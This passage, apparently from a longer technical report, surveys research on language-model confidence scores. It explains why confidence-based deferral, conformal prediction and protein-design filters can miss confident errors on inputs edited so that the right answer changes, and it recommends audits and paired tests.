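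This method did well against simpler scores on fact-checking and similar tasks, but the argument behind it is weak for matched pairs. The path comes from BERT, so it can't show whether the model that wrote the answer took the edit into account. The questions with "worn" and "banned" could also produce equally smooth paths, since both are ordinary English.

### Which lines of code need editing

A confidence score for a whole program can hide one bad line, so a score for each line may be more useful to a programmer. Gros and Devanbu (2025), in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, built a dataset for this purpose. GPT-4o and the smaller Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote functions for 1,775 problems. When a function failed its tests, two stronger models received the details of the failure and tried to repair the function with as few changes as possible. The researchers kept the smallest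 repair that passed all the tests and counted the lines it changed as wrong. If no repair worked, they compared the function with a reference solution instead.

They judged the scores mainly by Brier skill, which compares a method's Brier score B with that of always reporting the average rate:

skill = (B_ref − B) / B_ref, where B_ref = p(1 − p)

and p is the share of lines that need no editing. If p is 0.9, B_ref is 0.09. A skill of 0.2 then means a Brier score of 0.072. Perfect predictions have a skill of 1, and a negative skill is worse than always reporting the average.

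The table gives the results for lines written by GPT-4o. Rescaling fits two numbers on labelled examples to correct the general level of confidence.

| Method | Skill before rescaling | Skill after rescaling | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability in the line | −0.34 | 0.03 | 0.61 |
| Agreement with five further samples | −0.13 | 0.13 | 0.72 |
| Stated confidence for each line | −0.18 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
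| Probe of a 0.5-billion-parameter model | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.76 |
| Probe of a 7-billion-parameter model | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.78 |

A probe of a very small model that processes GPT-4o's code reached a skill of about 0.2, meaning its squared error was about 20% lower than that of always predicting the average rate. The probes also depended on training data similar to the test data. When Gros and Devanbu left one problem set out of the training, the small probe's skill on that set was at most 0.08 even after rescaling, and on one set of short functions it was zero. On functions from real GitHub projects, agreement with further samples did better than the small probe, with a skill of 0.19 after rescaling.

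Some of the signal carried over from code to ordinary language. The researchers applied the small probe, trained only on code, to 1,200 answers from the HaluBench collection, some correct and some invented. The probe could rank the answers to some extent, with an AUROC of 0.72. But it was overconfident, and its skill was only 0.07 after rescaling on the new data, so its scores were of little use as probabilities.

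This dataset would also suit a paired test that compares failing functions with their repaired versions. Some pairs differ by a single token, such as a wrong comparison operator. Gros and Devanbu scored only the functions as the models first wrote them, so their results don't show whether repairing a line improves its score.

### Checks from outside the model

An outside check can catch a mistake that the model doesn't detect. For programs, the strongest check is to run the code, because the result depends on what the code does and not on how familiar it looks. But this only reveals errors that the tests cover. If the same model writes both the program and the tests from an edited request, both may fail to reflect the edit, and the tests will then pass. Someone should derive at least a few tests directly from the changed condition.

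For proteins, stability predictors estimate how much a mutation changes folding stability (ΔΔG). They are a useful addition to AlphaFold's pLDDT, which tracks stability poorly, because they can suggest that a mutant may not fold even when pLDDT stays high. But many of them work from the wild-type structure, on the assumption that the mutant keeps it, so they can estimate how much a mutation weakens that structure but can't predict a new one. For A31P, energy calculations also scored the wrong shape as more favorable than the right one. A warning from a stability predictor is therefore a good reason to test the mutant in a laboratory, but the lack of a warning is only weak evidence that the predicted structure is right.

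A different model can serve as a check if its errors are different. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error in only 9.6% of cases. They used this by giving one model's answer to a second model, training a probe on the second model's hidden states, and combining it with the probe of the first:

score = (1 − λ) × (first model's probe) + λ × (second model's probe).

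On science questions answered by Qwen2.5-7B, that model's own probe detected self-consistent errors with an AUROC of 0.825. Adding a second model with 3 billion parameters raised this to 0.836 if the second model was a Qwen and 0.845 if it was a Llama. Adding one with about 70 billion parameters raised it to 0.869 for Qwen and 0.879 for Llama, so size mattered more than family. The large Llama model's probe scored 0.874 by itself, so most of the gain came from using a more capable model rather than from combining the two.

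The 9.6% is probably too optimistic for edited questions. It comes from questions about trivia and science facts, where different models have different gaps in their knowledge. Models are more likely to fail together when an edit exploits a famous riddle or a shared training set. BERT and RoBERTa, for example, were largely vulnerable on the same questions. Models with different designs can also make the same error. ESMFold usually responds more to mutations than AlphaFold, but both missed the change in U1A.

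### Training on pairs

The most direct repair is to add edited inputs with their new answers to the training data. As described earlier, this made BERT much less likely to repeat its old answers and taught X-ray verifiers to rank most matched pairs correctly.

Seo, Lim and Kim (2025), in *ADVICE*, train stated confidence on a different kind of pair, a right and a wrong answer to the same question. They first showed that the distribution of stated confidence was often nearly identical for different answers. They then trained three models on trivia questions with losses that include

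max(0, δ − (μ_right − μ_wrong)) and |1 − (μ_right + μ_wrong)|.

Here μ is the average confidence the model would state for each answer. The first loss is zero only if the right answer gets at least δ more confidence than the wrong one, and the second pushes the two values to add up to 1. The table shows AUROC before and after training.

| Questions | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
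| TriviaQA, used for training | 0.56 → 0.77 | 0.52 → 0.75 | 0.53 → 0.77 |
| MMLU, exam questions | 0.51 → 0.69 | 0.52 → 0.63 | 0.50 → 0.66 |
| LogiQA, logic questions | 0.51 → 0.58 | 0.52 → 0.59 | 0.51 → 0.58 |

Calibration improved on all three sets, but the improvement in ranking shrank on less similar questions and was small for logic. Training on pairs also wasn't always better than ConfTuner, which trains a model's confidence with a version of the Brier score. ConfTuner reached 0.71 on LogiQA with Gemma but only 0.54 with Llama.

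This training might not help with edited questions, and it could even make them worse. Seo and colleagues kept only questions that the model already answered correctly, and took the wrong answers from its less typical responses. A model could therefore reduce the loss by learning to give high confidence to whatever answer it would normally choose. On an edited question that it misunderstands, that is the old, wrong answer. To prevent this, the loss could compare one answer across two questions:

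max(0, δ − (c(q, a) − c(q′, a))),

where a is right for the original question q and wrong for the edited question q′. If δ is 0.5 and the model's confidence falls only from 0.90 to 0.88, the loss is 0.48.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Instead of supplying pairs, developers can let a model attempt questions and reward it for reporting accurate confidence. In CALIBER, Finlay and colleagues add up four rewards: one for a right answer, one for using the required format, and one each for confidence before and after reasoning. Both confidence rewards have the form

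1 − (p − t)²,

where p is the reported confidence and t is the target. Before reasoning, t is the share of the model's attempts at that question that are right, so six right answers in eight attempts give a target of 0.75. After reasoning, t is 1 if that particular answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward for right answers is necessary because a model could otherwise score well by giving bad answers with low confidence.

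CALIBER cut the calibration error of a 7-billion-parameter model by 52.5% on mathematics problems like those in training, compared with the best method that used a single confidence value. It also had the lowest calibration error and Brier score on graduate-level science questions and on trivia, which suggests that such training carries over to new subjects. The reward gives the right signal for edited questions that are in the training data, since a model that fails all eight attempts gets a target of 0, but it has little effect on them if they are rare.

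Stated confidence may not be the best score to train. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Fall Short*, compared it with a separate estimator, a copy of the model trained to predict from its hidden states whether an answer is right. The estimator's AUROC was 0.161 higher than that of reward-trained stated confidence on familiar question sets and 0.078 higher on unfamiliar ones. But too much training made the estimator worse on unfamiliar sets, where its Brier score rose from 0.184 to 0.258, slightly worse than always reporting 50%.

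A better confidence score could also help a model correct itself. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) found that the confidence ratings models wrote during reasoning rarely reflected their errors. The researchers then stopped solutions partway through, changed the latest ratings to 10%, 50% or 95%, and let four models continue. The models did respond to the inserted ratings. A detector could therefore insert a low rating, provided it can find the step where the model overlooked the edit.

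### Whether the gains hold on new kinds of edit

Training can help a model on new questions but not on new kinds of edit. BERT's training still helped when the test replaced names with ones it hadn't trained on, but those edits were of the same kind. Probes trained on injected bugs did much worse on ordinary programming errors, which differ more from the training examples.

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, give a possible reason. They trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering, then tested them on other topics. The correlation between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.04 to 0.73. But on questions unlike the training data, confidence mostly followed output consistency, which is

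1 − H / log M,

where H is the entropy of the model's probabilities for the M options. If a model gives 97% to one of four options and 1% to each of the others, its consistency is 0.88, whether or not that option is right.

For a Qwen model tested on new medical topics, trained confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). Confidence was far too high on many questions where the model consistently chose a wrong option. On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, the correlation with accuracy was 0.99. Across all test questions, confidence followed consistency more closely the further a question was from the training data. Yax and colleagues conclude that a model may be unable to detect such errors without outside information, because its false beliefs can be as firm as its true ones.

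These experiments used fairly small models that answered without reasoning, and they did not include edited questions. But they suggest that both signals could fail on a matched pair. A model that always repeats its answer to the original question is highly consistent, even though the edit made that answer wrong. A model that relies on how well it did on similar questions could also be overconfident, because the most similar question is the original, which it got right.

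A convincing test of a repair would use a kind of edit that was absent from training. For example, developers could train a model on questions with changed names and numbers, then test it on questions with added negations and reversed conditions. The test would also need control questions with harmless changes. Without them, a model that had only learned to lower its confidence on anything resembling a famous puzzle would appear to have improved.

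## Oversight that relies on a model's confidence

An organisation that uses someone else's model usually can't retrain it, and few organisations can afford to have a person check every output. A common compromise is selective prediction, which means accepting outputs with high confidence and sending the rest to a person or another check. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Chow's 1970 work on when a classifier should reject a case instead of risking an error. But if an edit to the input changes the correct answer and the model keeps its old answer and high confidence, the organisation accepts the wrong answer without further checks.

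### The threshold rule

Let c be the confidence in an output and τ the threshold. The rule is to accept the output if c ≥ τ and defer it if c < τ. Two numbers describe the result:

- coverage = accepted outputs / all outputs
- selective risk = wrong accepted outputs / accepted outputs

*GLiDE* (2026) distinguishes deferral from abstention, in which the model itself gives "I don't know" as its answer. A model has to learn to abstain, but deferral happens after the model answers, so the user can change the threshold at any time.

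A higher threshold usually lowers both coverage and risk. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off on school science questions. It used the probability of the chosen option as the confidence score and set thresholds to keep the error rate among accepted answers below 10%.

| Model | Error rate with everything accepted | Share accepted | Error rate among accepted answers |
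|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 12.6% | 84.9% | 7.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 69.5% | 6.7% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 22.3% | 29.4% | 5.4% |

Qwen gets about 126 of 1,000 questions wrong. Deferring its 151 least confident answers removes about 67 of those errors. Gemma needs far more deferrals to meet the same limit, partly because its confidence in right answers is often low.

The trade-off depends on how well confidence ranks the answers. Shen (2026) proves in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* that recalibration doesn't change the trade-off if the answers stay in the same order.

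High accuracy doesn't guarantee that a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. In Shen's tests, Gemma3-12B got 89.2% of science questions right, but the AUROC of its stated confidence was 0.509, where 0.5 is chance. Deferring its least confident answers would remove few more errors than deferring the same number at random.

### An invented example

Suppose a company gives a model 10,000 ordinary cases, and the model gets 500 of them wrong. The company sends the 2,000 cases that fall below a confidence threshold to reviewers, who correct the 400 errors among them. Then 200 edited cases arrive, each with a small change that makes the model's old answer wrong. The model repeats its old answer to each one with high confidence, so the company accepts 200 more wrong answers without review.

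| | Ordinary cases only | With 200 edited cases |
|---|---|---|
| Total cases | 10,000 | 10,200 |
| Model's accuracy | 95% | 93.1% |
| Share sent to review | 20% | 19.6% |
| Errors caught | 400 | 400 |
| Errors missed | 100 | 300 |
| Error rate among accepted cases | 1.25% | 3.7% |
| Share of errors caught | 80% | 57% |

The number of missed errors triples, while accuracy falls by less than two percentage points. The reviewers see the same 2,000 cases as before and find the same 400 errors, so nothing in their work suggests a problem. *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) reports accepted errors as a separate count. That count would reveal the change, but it requires knowing the right answers to accepted cases, which nobody checks in ordinary use.

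A stricter threshold may not help much. If the model's confidence is distributed the same way in the edited cases as in the other accepted cases, reviewing the less confident half of all accepted cases would add 4,100 reviews and catch only about 100 of the 200 new errors.

The example also assumes that reviewers catch every error they receive. If they missed a tenth of those errors, the total missed would rise from 300 to 340. *READY or Not* (2026) argues for measuring the reliability of the whole system, including the people who handle deferred cases.

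### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction offers a mathematical guarantee even when the model's confidence is inaccurate. It returns a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. A simple version works as follows:

1. Take n labelled examples that the model didn't train on. Score each by how poorly the right answer fits, for instance 1 minus the model's probability for it.
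2. Sort the scores and let q be the one at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. With 99 examples, this is the 90th smallest.
3. For a new question, return every answer whose score is at most q.

If q is 0.7, the set contains every answer that the model gives a probability of at least 30%. A set with several answers shows the user that the model is unsure.

The guarantee requires the labelled examples and the new question to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would make no statistical difference. The new question's score is then equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90.

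The guarantee is an average over all inputs. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) warns that the sets can contain the right answer too rarely for one group and too often for another. Suppose 2% of inputs are edited questions, and on each of them the model assigns 95% probability to the old answer and 3% to the right one. With q at 0.7, the set contains only the old answer, so the user sees one confident, wrong answer. If the sets contain the right answer for 91.8% of all other inputs, the overall figure is 0.98 × 91.8%, or 90%, so the guarantee holds even though the sets miss the right answer for every edited input.

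Even the average guarantee can fail if edited questions are rarer among the labelled examples than in later use. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) explains that the sets contain the right answer too rarely when harder kinds of input become more common. Salem and colleagues observed a similar problem with conformal risk control, the related method they used to set their thresholds. The error rate was supposed to exceed 10% in at most 5% of trials. It exceeded 10% in 9 to 11% of trials when the mix of questions stayed the same, and in up to 47% when the mix of easy and hard questions changed.

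A coverage guarantee for every input would solve the problem, but *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) cites proofs that no method can provide an exact one from limited data without further assumptions. The paper's method can guarantee coverage for groups that the user names in advance. As with multicalibration, someone must then be able to recognise edited inputs as a group.

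Robust versions of conformal prediction handle small changes to an input, but mainly changes that preserve the right answer. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) describes the usual approach, which requires that if the set for the original input contains the right answer, the set for the changed input does too. This helps with a typing error, but when an edit changes the right answer, the guarantee still covers the old one, as the robustness proof for the digit classifier did. Ordinary conformal prediction can also be oversensitive. *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) points out that two wordings of the same question can produce different sets even when the average guarantee holds.

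People can also manipulate a model's confidence deliberately, and *Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026) notes that standard conformal guarantees can fail on such inputs.

Strict limits on the error rate also require a lot of labelled data, because a small sample leaves the true rate uncertain. If a threshold fixed in advance accepts 29 answers and all of them are right, the true error rate could still be as high as 9.8% at the usual 95% confidence level. Shen calculated an upper bound on the true error rate at each threshold, using 200 labelled questions for each combination of model and question set. When the maximum allowed error rate was 20%, a threshold qualified for only three of the 22 combinations, and when the maximum was 10%, none qualified.

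Shen also took thresholds chosen on science questions and reused them on questions about common misconceptions. All five models tested exceeded the 20% limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. A threshold that works on one task can therefore fail on another even without edits to the input.

### Code and professional questions

*When to Answer and When to Defer* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) proposes sending low-confidence predictions about code to program-analysis tools or to people. Preliminary tests accepted the 80% of outputs with the highest confidence. On MBPP+, a set of short Python tasks, over 70% of the accepted programs were correct. On defect prediction, where the model judges whether existing code has a defect, accuracy was over 90%. The results don't include accuracy without deferral, so we can't tell how much deferral helped. A programmer would still have to test the accepted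 programs, since nearly 30% of them could be wrong.

The choice of confidence score can matter a great deal. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared average token likelihood with a second step in which the model checks its own answer. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on science questions, the self-check cut the error rate among the 80% of answers with the highest confidence from 36.9% to 27.1%. With a maximum error rate of 10%, a user could accept 46.3% of answers instead of 0.9%. On questions about common misconceptions, the self-check cut the error rate at the same 80% level by less, from 44.4% to 39.5%, and another likelihood score did better than the self-check. The paper warns that a self-check can be harmful if it gives wrong answers relatively high confidence, which is also the danger with edited questions.

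The largest comparison, *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026), collected 347,496 answers from six open reasoning models to questions about medicine, law, finance, mathematics and general knowledge. The best AUROC, 0.672, and the lowest calibration error, 0.148, came from different methods. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.603 and a calibration error of 0.279.

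When Khanmohammadi and colleagues used the scores to label answers "right" or "wrong", stated confidence identified only 14% of the wrong answers on average. The method with the best AUROC identified 29%, and the highest figure in the main comparison was 52%. At those settings, about half or more of the errors would have escaped review, even with no deliberate edits to the inputs. They warn against using the scores to approve answers automatically in medicine, finance or law.

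### Filters in protein design

Protein designers can generate far more candidate proteins than a laboratory can test, so they use confidence scores to choose which ones to make. AlphaFold's confidence scores are a poor guide to which of its predicted structures for a single protein is best, but designers mostly use the scores to compare different proteins, which is easier.

Garcia, Dixit and Rocklin (2026), in *Evaluating zero‐shot prediction of monomeric protein design success*, tested confidence-based filtering on 570 designed proteins with known laboratory results. A design succeeded if cells produced it and it dissolved, stayed as a single chain and had the intended pattern of helices and sheets. Keeping the half with the highest pLDDT, a structure-prediction model's confidence score, raised the success rate from 39% to 57%. For every 1,000 designs, that filter would discard about 395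 of 610 failures, but also 105 of 390 successes.

The AUROC ranged from 0.60 for AlphaFold 3's pLDDT to 0.72 for ESMFold's. Garcia and colleagues found no threshold that worked for every type of fold, because failed designs of easily predicted types often scored higher than successful designs of difficult ones. In the laboratory, some proteins dissolved but lacked the intended secondary structure, even though AlphaFold2 had given them a pLDDT above 82.

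Filters can help more with binders, proteins designed to attach to a chosen target. *Improving de novo protein binder design with deep learning* reported in 2023 that filtering with AlphaFold2 or RoseTTAFold raised success rates nearly tenfold. *VibeProteinBench* (2026) found that requiring an ipTM above 0.8 kept 94.1% of the real binders among 200 tested pairs of proteins. The filter's balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of binders and non-binders classified correctly, was 80%, which implies that about a third of the non-binders also passed.

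*Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) reports a larger project by Anthropic, in which two Claude models designed binders and ranked them mainly by the combined confidence of three structure-prediction models. In an earlier benchmark of 3,532 designs, this combination had an average precision of 0.66, compared with 0.55 for AlphaFold 3. Of the 1,320 new designs with usable measurements, 354 (27%) bound their targets. The ranking was useful, since 49% of the designs ranked first for each target in each campaign bound.

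Two outside laboratories measured the designs chosen for their high confidence scores, and nearly three quarters failed. The scores were used only to decide which designs to test, so a confident error led to one failed experiment. When a company accepts a chatbot's answer because its confidence is high, there may be no later test to catch an error.

Designers also can't assume that one predictor will find most of the good candidates. In *ProtDBench*, Liu, Ren and colleagues (2026) kept the 1% of designs that each of several predictors scored highest on ipTM, a confidence score. The predictors found largely different sets of real binders, so requiring them to agree would discard many successes.

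Using a model to choose designs also weakens the guarantees of conformal prediction, because the model's predictions determine which new inputs it is applied to. *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022) introduced a version of conformal prediction for this situation.

### Why confidence is still worth using

A confidence score can be worth using even if it misses edited cases. In the invented example, reviewing the 2,000 least confident of the 10,000 ordinary cases caught 400 errors, while reviewing 2,000 at random would catch only about 100. With the 200 edited cases added, 2,000 random reviews would miss about 563 of the 700 errors, while selecting cases by low confidence would miss 300.

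Many confidence scores also take little extra computation, since they come from the same run of the model that produces the answer. The case for using them is weaker when the score ranks answers almost at random, as with Gemma3-12B, or when the missed errors are unusually serious. A patient's new allergy may be one changed line in a long record, but ignoring it could do more harm than many ordinary mistakes. A sensible policy is therefore to check low-confidence outputs and still run some checks when confidence is high.

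### Random audits

In a random audit, people check a sample of outputs regardless of the model's confidence. The sample has to come from the accepted outputs, because reviewers already see the rest. Auditors should also work out the right answer before they see the model's.

In the invented example, an audit of 400 accepted cases would find about five errors on average before the edited cases arrive and about 15 afterwards. Chance would rarely cause a difference that large. The audit increases the number of reviews by a fifth and corrects few errors directly, but it reveals that the error rate has tripled. A smaller audit might miss the increase. If the auditors check only 50 accepted cases, there is a 29% chance that none of the 200 edited cases is among them.

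### Paired tests before deployment

A paired test can reveal the problem before any real case is at risk. The company should run it with the same prompt, confidence score and threshold it plans to use, and repeat it whenever the model changes. The most useful result for oversight is the share of edited inputs on which the model gives a wrong answer with confidence above the threshold.

Multiplying this share by the frequency of such edits gives a forecast of missed errors. If the model makes accepted errors on 60% of edited inputs, and 2% of incoming cases contain such an edit, the company should expect about 120 missed errors of this kind in 10,000 cases. The frequency of edits may be a guess at first, but audits can improve the estimate later.

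A good result on a small test is only weak evidence that accepted errors are rare. If a test of 50 edited inputs finds none, their true rate could still be as high as about 6%.

### Checks triggered by the type of input

Some inputs should get an outside check no matter how confident the model is. A laboratory could require an experiment before relying on the predicted structure of any engineered mutant. A software team could run extra tests whenever a change affects a comparison or a permission check. A company that reuses a standard question could send it to a person whenever one of its conditions changes.

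Organisations often have both the original input and the edited one. Version-control software records which lines of code changed, and a biologist who introduces a mutation knows the wild-type sequence. An ordinary program can compare the two versions and trigger a check when they differ, without relying on the model to detect the edit.

Suppose a rule in the invented example selects 600 of the accepted cases, including 180 of the 200 edited ones. Reviewing them would cut the missed errors from 300 to 120, even if they included no ordinary errors. Reviewing 600 randomly chosen accepted cases would catch only about 22 errors.

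Setting a separate threshold for each type of input needs fewer resources, but it works only if right answers tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones within that type. Salem and colleagues set separate thresholds for easy, medium and hard questions. For Qwen3-4B, this reduced the error rate among accepted answers from 7.0% to 1.8%, but also the share of answers accepted from 84.9% to 47.8%. They based the difficulty groups on the model's own confidence, so an edited question that the model answered confidently but wrongly would count as easy.

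If no threshold is safe for a group, the method uses the threshold for a broader group, which could still accept the edited cases. When a paired test has shown that confidence is unreliable for a type of input, it is safer to send every input of that type to an outside check. Rules like these miss edits that nobody anticipated, so new rules should be added to cover the errors that auditors find.
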